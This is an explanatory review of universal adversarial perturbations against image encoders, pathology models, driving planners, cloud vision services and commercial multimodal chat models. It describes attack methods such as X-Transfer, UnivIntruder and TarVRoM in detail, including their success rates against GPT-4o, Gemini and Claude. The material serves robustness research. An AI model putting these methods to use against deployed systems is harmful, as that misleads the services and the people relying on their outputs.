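CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a widely reused design for such networks. It trains two networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes each picture's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts one CLIP encoder's training data at about 400 million picture–caption pairs from the web.

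For picture j in a batch of b pairs, the loss is

−log( e^(s_jj/τ) / (e^(s_j1/τ) + … + e^(s_jb/τ)) )

where s_jk is the cosine similarity between picture j and caption k. The number τ, which the model also learns, sets how much small differences in similarity matter. With τ = 0.05 and two captions, a similarity of 0.30 for the right one and 0.20 for the wrong one gives the right caption a probability of 88%. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

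A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. It embeds the picture and a sentence for each label, such as "an image of a dog", then picks the label whose sentence embedding is most similar to the picture's. The user can change the labels at any time, so a useful attack has to work even when the attacker doesn't know them.

Many vision-language models also contain a CLIP image encoder. A connecting module passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same encoder from OpenAI, while BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 share one from the EVA-CLIP family. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), an attack computed on CLIP encoders alone must disturb the victim's encoder, and the disturbance must then persist through the connecting module and the language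 model and change the answer.

### How X-Transfer builds its perturbation

Huang and colleagues designed X-Transfer to find one perturbation δ that works on many CLIP encoders. It ignores labels and captions and changes the embeddings instead:

minimise the average of cos(f_i(x + δ), f_i(x)) over pictures x and surrogates i, with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 12/255

Here f_i is the image encoder of surrogate i. The attack starts from random values, because at δ = 0 the cosine is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. It then takes sign steps of 0.5/255, averaging over batches of 1,024 pictures, and projects δ back into the budget. The formula averages similarities rather than embeddings, so it can combine encoders whose embeddings have different lengths.

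A large change in the embedding does not guarantee a wrong label. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "dog" at (1, 0), "cat" at (0, 1), and a picture of a dog at (0.8, 0.6). A perturbation that moves the picture to (0.6, 0.8) changes its label to "cat", although the cosine with the original embedding is still 0.96. A perturbation that moves it to (0.8, −0.6) lowers the cosine to 0.28, but the label is still "dog". The objective relies on large changes usually causing errors, whatever the labels are.

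Computing gradients on every surrogate at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer picks only k encoders from a pool of N each time. It gives each encoder an upper-confidence-bound score and takes the k highest:

score_i = R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a moving average of the cosine for encoder i, which is high when the perturbation has hardly changed that encoder's embeddings. The second term raises the score of encoders that the attack has rarely picked, where n_i is the number of times it has picked encoder i and n is the total number of picks. After 2,000 picks, an encoder with R = 0.7 and 200 picks scores 0.98. An easier encoder with R = 0.4 but only 40 picks scores 1.02, so it ranks higher. After 20 more picks of the easier encoder, its score falls to about 0.90 and the harder one ranks above it.

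### What a larger pool adds

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine CLIP encoders that were in none of the pools. Success again means relative loss of accuracy. The last column averages eight datasets.

| Encoders in the pool | Used at each step | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | STL10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 19.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 52.1% | 46.8% | 69.2% |
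| 32 | 8 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 50.4% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 57.1% | 75.6% |

CIFAR-10 leaves attacks little room for improvement, because an encoder that falls from 90% accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing has already lost 89% of its accuracy. With the perturbation added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder labelled 87.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures "ship" and 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures "ray". These resemble the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. On ImageNet, the most common label, "jay", accounted for only 18% of pictures.

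The selection rule contributes much less than the pool of encoders does. When X-Transfer picked encoders at random from the pool of 16, average success was 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the upper-confidence-bound rule. Random choice therefore achieved 18.5 of the 20.8 percentage points gained by using the pool of 16 instead of a single surrogate. Huang and colleagues call the random result significantly poorer and credit the reward, R, as the main driver of success, but the variety of encoders appears to matter more. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of computing on one graphics processor instead of 8.0.

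Adding surrogates does not help every attack. ETU, an earlier method with a loss designed for CLIP, averaged 49.8% success with one surrogate and 48.2% with the pool of 16. The choice of images matters less than the choice of loss. Building the perturbation on MSCOCO photographs instead of ImageNet lowered X-Transfer's average success only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

The larger pools also share training data with more of the victims. A comparison of the published lists of encoders shows that the pool of 16 includes encoders trained on the same data as two of the nine victims. The pool of 32 adds the data of a third victim, and the pool of 64 adds the data of a fourth. OpenAI trained the other five victims on a collection that none of the surrogates used. Some of the gain from 69.2% to 75.6% may therefore come from shared training data rather than from the number of surrogates. The larger pools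 are also less varied than their size suggests, since they include several pairs of snapshots from consecutive stages of the same training run.

### From encoders to vision-language models

The results vary much more across vision-language models. The table gives the relative loss of performance for the perturbation from the pool of 64. MSCOCO and Flickr30k test captioning, and OK-VQA and VizWiz test question answering.

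| Model | Image encoder | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

The 64.1% for BLIP2 is a drop in CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. It does not mean that 64.1% of the captions were wrong.

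BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 have the same type of encoder, yet on VizWiz one lost two-thirds of its accuracy and the other almost none, so the encoder type cannot explain the gap. The two also differ in language model and image size. Huang and colleagues built the perturbation at 224 by 224 pixels and stretched it to 364 by 364 for BLIP2 and 448 by 448 for MiniGPT-4, which blurs and enlarges its details. A model that often answers from the wording of the question alone would also lose little accuracy when the image changes.

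In all four models, going from 32 to 64 surrogates increased the damage to captions but slightly reduced the damage on VizWiz, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. A larger pool therefore does not strengthen the attack on every task.

X-Transfer also has a targeted version, which moves every picture's embedding towards that of a sentence the attacker chooses. With 64 surrogates and ten such sentences, the nine CLIP encoders chose the target sentence over the ordinary labels 80.4% of the time on average. BLIP2 captioned a view of a city at dusk "a photo of a shark flying over a city" when the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge". Most captions followed their targets less closely. The average overlap in wording, measured by BLEU-4 on a scale of 0 to 100, was between about 10 and 18 for every model.

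The opposite comparison keeps the language model fixed and changes the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) did this with several versions of LLaVA, all with adversarially trained encoders. Adversarial examples transferred well among the versions with CLIP encoders and between two versions with encoders from another family, AdvXL, but poorly between the two groups. Taken with the results for BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, this suggests that attacks transfer more readily between models with related encoders, while the rest of the model determines how much harm they do.

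An attack designed for one kind of vision-language model can still be far stronger than X-Transfer. On Mantis-CLIP, which accepts several pictures at once, *LAMP* reports that its own perturbation succeeds 72.6% of the time on captions and 73.4% on questions, compared with 23.2% and 29.5% for X-Transfer.

### Seven pathology models

Universal perturbations have also been tested outside the CLIP family, on pathology models. Several organisations have trained large encoders on microscope images of tissue, and other developers build diagnostic tools on them. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven of these encoders, all vision transformers, with a perturbation called UTAP. Like X-Transfer, UTAP minimises the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, but its budget was larger, at 20 on the 0 to 255 scale.

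For each encoder, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to recognise nine types of tissue from clean images. They built a perturbation on one encoder, UNI2-h, from 900 images, which took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. On unseen images, accuracy with UNI2-h fell from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to guessing. The same perturbation, built without access to the other encoders, reduced accuracy with Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and with Prov-Gigapath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect.

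The perturbation was weaker on tissue images from a different collection with six tumour types, where accuracy fell by about 20%.

To reduce overfitting to UNI2-h, the attack randomly masked parts of the input and ignored the encoder's attention layers when it computed gradients. Removing these measures made the perturbation stronger on UNI2-h and weaker on the other encoders. Larger steps kept increasing the damage to UNI2-h, but the damage to the other encoders peaked at an intermediate step size.

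Wang, Yang and colleagues then built perturbations using pools of several encoders, switching to a randomly chosen encoder from the pool every eight steps. Perturbations built with a larger pool transferred more broadly and evenly to encoders outside it, but had a weaker effect on each encoder in the pool.

A simple linear model reproduces this trade-off. Suppose each network's gradient has one part of length 1 in a direction that all networks share, and another part of length 1 in a direction of its own. The attacker adds up the gradients of m networks and takes a step of length 1 along the sum. The loss then rises by √((m + 1)/m) for a network in the pool and by √(m/(m + 1)) for one outside it:

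| Networks in the pool | Rise in loss, inside the pool | Rise in loss, outside the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

As the pool grows, the direction the networks share matters more relative to their separate directions. Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks, which fits the shrinking gains that Huang and colleagues found with 32 and 64 encoders. If the networks share no direction, the rise for a network outside the pool is zero, however large the pool is.

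The fixed number of steps may also explain the pathology results, because each encoder in a larger pool received fewer of them. With 1,800 steps in total, each encoder in a pool of six gets about 300. A longer run might recover some of the lost strength.

The seven encoders are also not all independent, since three come from the company Bioptimus and two from the company Paige. But the perturbation for UNI2-h, which comes from neither company, was highly effective on Paige's Virchow2. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that encoders trained separately on tissue images learn to represent them in similar ways.

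### Driving planners, where transfer nearly vanished

Driving planners gave the opposite result in June 2026. These networks turn camera images into a path for the car by scoring a fixed set of paths and choosing the best. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of them in simulation: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. A driving score between 0 and 1 measured how safely and smoothly the car drove.

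A single perturbation added to every frame from the front camera lowered the driving score of the planner it was built for, so these perturbations were universal across images. The score fell by 42% for DiffusionDrive, 76% for GTRS-DP, 51% for GTRS-Aug and 28% for GTRS-Dense. On GTRS-DP, perturbations computed separately for each frame lowered the score slightly less, by 74%.

The perturbations hardly transferred between models, however. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no effect between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. Within the GTRS family, the perturbation built on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.862 to 0.776, and the one built on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.875 to 0.808. By comparison, GTRS-DP's own perturbation lowered its score to 0.09. The study's attack success rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts any fall in the score as a success.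 For example, GTRS-DP's perturbation has a 100% success rate on GTRS-Aug, even though it lowered that planner's score by only about 0.03.

DiffusionDrive and GTRS have different image encoders, and they also shrink the camera picture to different sizes, 256 by 1,024 pixels for DiffusionDrive and 512 by 2,048 for GTRS. Resizing can erase a perturbation. For example, halving each side of a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels completely removes a pattern of one-pixel stripes that alternate between +8 and −8. Part of the failure to transfer may therefore come from resizing rather than from the difference in encoders. But transfer was weak even among the GTRS planners, which share an encoder design and picture size.

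The objective could be another reason. X-Transfer and UTAP disturb the encoder's output in any direction, while Bouzidi and colleagues pushed the planner towards particular dangerous paths, and the planner's path also depends on everything after the encoder. They also tested an attack on the encoder's features, computed for each frame with full access to the planner. It lowered the scores of the GTRS planners by 19% to 23% but did not lower DiffusionDrive's, so a planner can apparently tolerate considerable disturbance in its encoder. Bouzidi and colleagues built each perturbation on only one planner, and suggest that using a pool of planners and random resizing would improve transfer.

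In driving research, "universal" can have an even narrower meaning. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) builds a perturbation for the frames of a single driving video, with full access to the attacked network's gradients. It changed steering by an average of 29.2° in one driving network and 3.54° in another.

### Roadside patches and a misplaced number

A study of vision-language models for driving seems to contradict the planner results. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed printed-looking patches on a simulated bus shelter and a simulated billboard. The table shows how often each model recommended the unsafe action at a pedestrian crossing:

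| Patch optimised on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three models | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The rates for other models' patches are high, but a patch's colours can be as strong as a printer allows, with no budget of 8/255 or 12/255. The attackers optimised each patch with about 6,000 queries to the source model and tested it in the same two driving scenes. The researchers also measured how often each model gave unsafe advice without a patch, but the rates in the table are not adjusted for this.

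Fernandez and colleagues' own numbers do not support their conclusion that shared encoders drive transfer. They base it on the finding that attacks transfer better between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they class as CLIP-based, than between either model and OmniDrive. They define the transfer rate as success on the victim divided by success on the source model. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, that is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but they report 0.85, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4%. With the correct value, the average transfer rate is 0.91 between OmniDrive and LeapVAD, compared with 0.86 between Dolphins and LeapVAD. The highway scene results contain the same error, and correcting it reverses the order there too.

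On each of the three models, the patch optimised on all three was weaker than the patch made for that model alone, as in the pathology study. It was also weaker than the best patch made for another model. Optimising on more models therefore did not help here, perhaps because the gradient-free search had too few queries to find a patch that worked well on all three.

### How far shared encoders and data explain the results

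The planner results show that working across many images is not enough to make a perturbation transfer between models. Similarity between encoders explains transfer better, but patches can transfer poorly even within one family of encoders. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) optimised universal patches for infrared images on one CLIP-type encoder and tested them on others. Patches made on OpenAI's encoder succeeded on 94% to 100% of images on that encoder, depending on the dataset, but averaged only 31% to 51% across the victim encoders. Patches made on MetaCLIP, another CLIP-type encoder, averaged 13% to 28%.

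The attacker also doesn't always need a CLIP encoder to attack one. The plain ensemble version of Meta-UAP, built on three ImageNet classifiers, did slightly better against the same nine victims (50.8%) than X-Transfer with a single CLIP surrogate (48.4%). Two earlier methods that built their perturbations on convolutional CLIP encoders reached only about 25%. The methods differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but variety among the surrogates seems able to make up for their being less closely related to the victims.

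The perturbations visibly reflect the encoders' training data. Most X-Transfer perturbations look like buildings mixed with scraps of text. When Huang and colleagues used encoders fine-tuned on aerial and satellite photographs, the perturbations looked like aerial photographs, whether they were built from such photographs or from ImageNet. This supports a link between an encoder's training data and its weaknesses, but resemblance alone does not show that encoders trained on the same data are vulnerable to more of the same attacks. Testing that would require encoders that differ only in their training data, with a surrogate pool of fixed size and design.

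Further training can largely remove a weakness that an encoder would otherwise share with similar encoders. Huang and colleagues also attacked FARE and TeCoA, two CLIP encoders fine-tuned to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255. On average, the encoders lost only 13.4% and 6.6% of their accuracy, respectively, to X-Transfer's ℓ∞ perturbation, although its size limit was six times larger than the one used in their training. A universal patch, which can change the pixels in a small area by any amount, still removed about 96% of each encoder's accuracy.

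## Tests on deployed commercial services

Unlike researchers testing an attack in the laboratory, an attacker who targets a commercial image service usually doesn't know which network it uses or what its labels mean. Several groups have tested how much this matters by sending perturbed images to services from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and others. Their success rates range from a few percent to more than 90%, partly because the groups define a wrong answer very differently.

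### What a service hides

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) lists the main ways that attacks on commercial services differ from laboratory tests. The service's network may be far larger than any surrogate and have an unusual architecture. Its training set is secret, can change, and is larger and noisier than a research dataset. Amazon says its service keeps learning from new data, so a perturbation that works today may fail after an update.

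Services are also designed for high-resolution photographs. When Mao and colleagues sent Amazon's Rekognition a small picture of the digit zero, it returned "text", "number" and "symbol" but not "zero". Results on tiny research pictures may therefore not predict how well attacks work on such a service. A service may also resize, compress or filter a picture before its network receives it. Any of these steps can weaken a faint perturbation, and customers cannot see whether they happen.

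### What counts as a wrong answer

A laboratory classifier gives one label from a list the attacker knows, while a cloud service returns several labels from a much longer list, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "sports" (91.7% confidence), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but a rule that requires "baseball" to rank first would count the answer as an error.

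Mao and colleagues therefore sent unaltered pictures of each class to each service and selected by hand the returned labels that fit the class. They set a minimum confidence of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose services give many labels low scores. They counted a perturbed picture as misclassified if no acceptable label scored above the minimum.

A simpler rule counts any change in the first label as a success. Either rule can count a success that the other does not, as these invented answers for the baseball show. The acceptable labels are "sports" and "baseball", and the minimum confidence is 50%.

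| Answer to the perturbed picture | Has the first label changed? | Misclassified under Mao and colleagues' rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere 88%, sports 85%, baseball 75% | Yes | No |
| Sports 48%, sphere 40%, baseball 35% | No | Yes |
| Fruit 90%, food 85%, sphere 60% | Yes | Yes |

Only the fruit is a clear mistake. Mao and colleagues' rule also counts pictures that the service got wrong before the attack. Their lists came from answers to unaltered pictures, so a sensible label that a service gives only to perturbed pictures would count as an error.

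### Four cloud platforms and 180 settings

Mao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud on two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and labelling faces as male or female. Google did not offer gender labelling.

Most of the surrogates were ResNets of three depths, with or without pretraining on ImageNet. The researchers trained them on unaltered, randomly altered or adversarial images, and included a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3 for comparison. Combining the surrogates with nine attack algorithms gave 180 settings, and 200 starting images per task gave 36,000 adversarial images. One of the nine algorithms was UAP, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original method for universal perturbations.

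The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5/255, well above the 16/255 common in laboratory tests. Some of the noise is visible at this size, and Mao and colleagues call their experiment a stress test.

To separate the influences on success, they fitted a regression that adds up separate terms:

misclassification rate ≈ platform + algorithm + surrogate training

UAP was the baseline, so its algorithm term is zero and the platform terms are its estimated rates for ResNets trained on plain pictures without pretraining. The table compares these rates with the averages over all ResNet settings in the object task.

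| Platform | Misclassified, average of all algorithms | Misclassified, UAP (estimate) | Surrogate's wrong label also returned, average of all algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 23.5% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 19.6% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

An attacker who chose a platform and a ResNet setting at random would succeed on about 14% of pictures. Aliyun had the lowest misclassification rate but was among the most likely to make the same mistake as the surrogate model. The researchers warn against using these results to rank the companies, because the ten classes, the label lists and the confidence limits all affect the results.

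### How the universal perturbation ranked

UAP's rates for single platforms are only estimates, because the regression assumes that changing the algorithm has the same effect on every platform. In the face task, it puts UAP's rate for labelling women as men on Rekognition at −0.8%, which is impossible. Averages over the platforms do not depend on this assumption, and the regression terms give these for the object task:

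| Algorithm | How it works | Average misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | One step towards the least likely label | 21.7% |
| FGSM | One step away from the true label | 21.2% |
| PGD | Ten steps away from the true label | 14.2% |
| LLC | Many steps towards the least likely label | 14.1% |
| UAP | One perturbation for all pictures | 13.9% |
| R-FGSM | A random step, then a gradient step | 13.9% |
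| CW2 | Searches for a small targeted perturbation | 9.2% |
| BL-BFGS | Searches for a small targeted perturbation | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | Searches for the smallest untargeted perturbation | 8.9% |

UAP did about as well as PGD, an image-specific attack. It also beat DeepFool by five points, although it builds its perturbation from DeepFool's steps. DeepFool stops at the surrogate model's decision boundary, so its perturbation may be too small to fool a victim model whose boundary lies slightly further away.

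UAP was much weaker on faces. It made the services label women as men 2.9% of the time and men as women 3.8% of the time, compared with 12.1% and 10.8% for FGSM. This may be partly because there are only two labels, so a fixed vector that pushes women towards "male" may also push men further from "female", as it would in a two-label linear classifier. FGSM can choose a different direction for each face.

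### Noise that did better than the attacks

Perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm succeeded more often, with a correlation above 0.8. The correlation between success rate and the ℓ∞ norm was at most 0.41 and disappeared once the researchers accounted for the ℓ2 norm.

They then tried an attack that uses no gradients. They moved every colour value up or down by 0.1 at random, and redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. These pictures fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. The average, 29.4%, is higher than that of any algorithm in the table.

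Noise at this strength can evidently lower a service's confidence in the right label. But FGSM also changes nearly every colour value by the maximum allowed, so size alone cannot explain why the noise did better. The search may have favoured easy pictures, since noise is most likely to fool a surrogate on pictures close to its decision boundary. Mao and colleagues found that attacks also transfer better on pictures that the surrogate gets wrong even when they are unperturbed. A fairer control would draw the noise once per picture and keep every result. Without it, there is no way to tell how much of UAP's 13.9% comes from its adversarial pattern, from visible noise or from the services' ordinary mistakes.

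### Which laboratory findings held

Single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones, as they had in the laboratory. FGSM beat PGD by 7.0 points, and Step-LLC beat LLC by 7.6. Perturbation size could also explain part of this difference. R-FGSM takes only one gradient step too, yet it did no better than PGD. It apparently uses half of the allowed perturbation on a random step first, so the two steps cancel wherever they point in opposite directions. This leaves about half of the colour values unchanged and makes the ℓ2 norm about 71% of FGSM's.

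Mao and colleagues found that the services returned the same wrong label as the surrogate model for 6.6% of pictures on average. The two targeted algorithms, CW2 and BL-BFGS, did worse on this measure than most of the untargeted ones. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that targeted attacks almost never transfer, which Mao and colleagues call only partly right given the 6.6% rate. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a service would return the same label for the unaltered picture, because a broad label such as "sports" could appear without any attack.

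Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler surrogates work better did not hold in general. On objects, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well against the services. On faces, the 18-layer network did about two points better than the 50-layer one. Among VGG networks, VGG-16 beat VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 by about eight points. The researchers conclude that an intermediate depth is best, but they tested only one network of each VGG depth, so the advantage could be specific to that particular VGG-16 network. Demontis and colleagues defined complexity differently, by how much the loss varies with the training sample, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

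Nor did VGG surrogates dominate, as an earlier comparison of 18 networks had found. The best architecture depended on the attack algorithm.

Another laboratory rule concerns how confident the surrogate should be in its wrong answer. In CW2, the setting κ controls the gap between the surrogate's highest and second-highest scores. A larger gap did not reliably help against the services. Rescaling the scores changes the gap without changing the labels, so the gap is a poor measure of confidence. When Mao and colleagues instead measured the gap between the two labels' probabilities, attack success rose steadily as that gap grew.

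Pretraining made the surrogates about five points more accurate and presumably more like the services' networks. On objects, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the rate of matching mistakes by 2.0. On faces, it raised both error rates. Greater accuracy on the task therefore doesn't necessarily make a surrogate more useful. The platform and the algorithm mattered most, and the other factors explained little of the variation in the object task.

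### From 23% to 85% on Google Cloud Vision

Papers that introduce new attack methods often report much higher rates on real services. In *StyLess*, Liang and Xiao (2023) attacked Google Cloud Vision with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. A strong combination of existing methods succeeded on 75.6% of pictures, and adding their method raised this to 85.2%.

StyLess tries to make the attack independent of what the paper calls style, such as colours, textures and lighting. Liang and Xiao represent style by the average and spread of an early layer's outputs. At every step, they make ten copies of the surrogate, randomly alter these two quantities in each, and add the copies' gradients to the original network's. In laboratory tests, this raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v3 from 46.2% to 68.3%.

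Their test on Google differs from Mao and colleagues' in almost every respect:

| | Mao and colleagues | Liang and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Average of nine basic algorithms | 50 steps with momentum, picture transformations and altered surrogates |
| Surrogate | ResNets for ten classes | ResNet-50 for 1,000 classes |
| Budget | 25.5/255 | 16/255 |
| Pictures | 200 from ten classes | 1,000 from all 1,000 classes |
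| Success | No acceptable label above 50% confidence | First label changes |
| Rate on Google | 23.2% | 75.6% without StyLess, 85.2% with it |

Liang and Xiao used the smaller perturbation budget, so the budget cannot explain the gap. The attack method probably explains much of it. Mao and colleagues' average includes weak attacks, and their results improve a good deal with a better choice. Adding their regression terms for Google, FGSM and VGG-16 gives an estimated rate of 45%. In laboratory tests, momentum and transformations have substantially improved iterative attacks.

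The rule for success probably matters as well. Many ImageNet classes are breeds or varieties, so a service can give several correct labels for one picture, some broader than others. If "dog" and "mammal" swap places, the first label changes but the answer is no worse. Liang and Xiao do not report how often ordinary noise changes the first label, so it is unclear how many of their successes are real mistakes. The comparison between their two attacks is more reliable because both used the same pictures and the same rule.

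Liang and Xiao's perturbations were also image-specific, unlike UAP's, whose estimated rate on Google was only 23.5%.

### A fixed perturbation for a chosen label

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports much higher success rates for universal perturbations. Its attack, UnivIntruder, tries to make the victim model output a label the attacker chooses. To build the perturbation, the attacker needs only a public CLIP model, public images that need not resemble the victim's data, and the names of the victim's labels, and sends the victim model no queries. The paper reports success rates of up to 84% on image search services, including Google and Baidu, and up to 80% on vision-language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

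A perturbation built on unrelated pictures could depend on whatever those pictures have in common. UnivIntruder therefore optimises the change in CLIP's embedding rather than the embedding itself. If the picture shows a dog and the target is "cat", the perturbation should move the picture's embedding in the same direction as the step from the text embedding of "dog" to that of "cat". Features that the clean and perturbed pictures share then largely cancel out.

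The 84% and 80% are the highest rates in their groups, so they do not describe a typical service or target. In 2026, another team tested UnivIntruder on images that had not been used to construct the perturbation, and the attack succeeded 17.9% of the time on GPT-4o, 21.1% on Gemini 2.0 and 10.9% on Claude. The team's targets were photographs, but it aimed UnivIntruder at text prompts, so a caption that names the target object may still differ too much from the target photograph's caption to count as a success. The model versions had also changed.

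### Steering the captions of commercial chat models

The retest comes from *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, which Hui Lu and colleagues first posted in January 2026. Multimodal large language models (MLLMs) accept pictures as well as text. The researchers' own attack, TarVRoM, builds one perturbation for each target photograph. Adding it to any other picture should make the model describe that picture as if it were the target.

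Lu and colleagues used 100 target photographs. For each, they made a perturbation from 20 pictures, with a budget of 16/255, and tested it on 30 others. They computed the perturbations using several public image encoders and no gradients from the commercial models.

To score an attack, the commercial model writes one caption for the target photograph and one for the perturbed picture. A language model then rates how similar the two captions are in meaning, and the attack succeeds if the rating exceeds 0.3. These are the success rates on new pictures and on the pictures used for construction:

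| Attack | GPT-4o, new | GPT-4o, construction | Gemini 2.0, new | Gemini 2.0, construction | Claude, new | Claude, construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3.4% | 91.2% | 3.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3% | 93.0% | 3.1% | 85.4% | 2.6% | 18.0% |
| UnivIntruder | 17.9% | 15.0% | 21.1% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Plain universal attack | 38.0% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 61.3% | 8.7% | 13.8% |
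| TarVRoM | 61.7% | 85.5% | 56.7% | 75.5% | 15.9% | 25.0% |

M-Attack and FOA-Attack compute a separate perturbation for each picture. These perturbations fool GPT-4o more than 90% of the time on the pictures they were made for, but almost never on other pictures. The 3% success rate on other pictures also shows that unrelated captions rarely pass the 0.3 threshold by chance. The plain universal attack is Lu and colleagues' own baseline, which combines FOA-Attack's objective with a standard method for targeted universal perturbations.

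The threshold of 0.3 is fairly lenient. TarVRoM's average similarity on new pictures was only 0.27 for GPT-4o, although 61.7% of attacks succeeded. Even if every failed attack had scored zero, the successful ones would have averaged only about 0.44 (0.27/0.617). Many of the successful captions must therefore share only part of the target's meaning.

A second measure supports this. Lu and colleagues gave each target three keywords. On new pictures, GPT-4o's caption matched at least one keyword 52.0% of the time, at least two 34.5%, and all three 9.9%. The attack could therefore often fool a system that only has to detect a cat, but it would rarely make a system misread a whole scene in a particular way.

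Claude resisted every attack better than the other two models. Even perturbations made for a single picture succeeded against it at most 18.0% of the time, so its resistance cannot be mainly due to the difficulty of making one perturbation work on many pictures. Claude's image encoder may differ more from the public ones, or Anthropic may process pictures differently, but outside tests cannot distinguish these explanations. Lu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The rates in the table are for older versions and may not apply to the companies' current products.

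### More pictures, less overfitting

TarVRoM's perturbation generalised much better when the researchers constructed it from more pictures. On GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| Construction pictures | Plain universal attack, new pictures | TarVRoM, new pictures | TarVRoM, construction pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7% | 9.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 27.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 23.3% | 42.3% | 87.0% |
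| 20 | 38.0% | 61.7% | 85.5% |

A perturbation made from only two pictures can exploit details specific to them, so it works almost as well on those two as an image-specific attack but fails on others. The success rate on new pictures was still rising steeply when the set reached 20 pictures, so larger sets might give better results.

TarVRoM and the plain universal attack both compare random crops of the perturbed picture with random crops of the target. A single crop of the target may show only background, which makes the gradient erratic. Unlike the plain universal attack, TarVRoM averages over several crops, and averaging m independent gradients divides their variance by m. It also includes a crop of the region where the surrogate's attention is highest, and gives more weight to parts of the perturbed picture that already resemble the target.

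On GPT-4o, averaging over several crops raised the success rate on new pictures from 38.0% to 46.7%. Adding the attention-based crop raised it to 51.0%, and adding the weighting raised it to 52.0%. The learned starting point added the remaining 9.7 points, for a final rate of 61.7%.

### What the learned start adds

Lu and colleagues learn the starting point with Reptile, a meta-learning method that needs no second derivatives. They begin with a shared perturbation v, adapt it to each of several targets for a few steps, and then move v part of the way towards the average of the adapted perturbations:

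v ← Π(v + η · (average of adapted perturbations − v))

Here η sets how far v moves, and Π brings it back within the budget. Suppose one colour value in v is 2, and adapting v to each of three targets changes it to 6, 4 and −1. The average is 3, so with η = 0.5 the value in v becomes 2.5. Changes shared by many targets accumulate in v, while those that differ between targets tend to cancel.

The attacker then adapts v to one target, using the 20 construction pictures and the surrogates' gradients. Unlike the original MAP, the finished perturbation needs no gradient from the victim and no further step on each new picture. Lu and colleagues also compared their learned start with a start from zero, with the rest of the attack unchanged. On new pictures, the success rates were:

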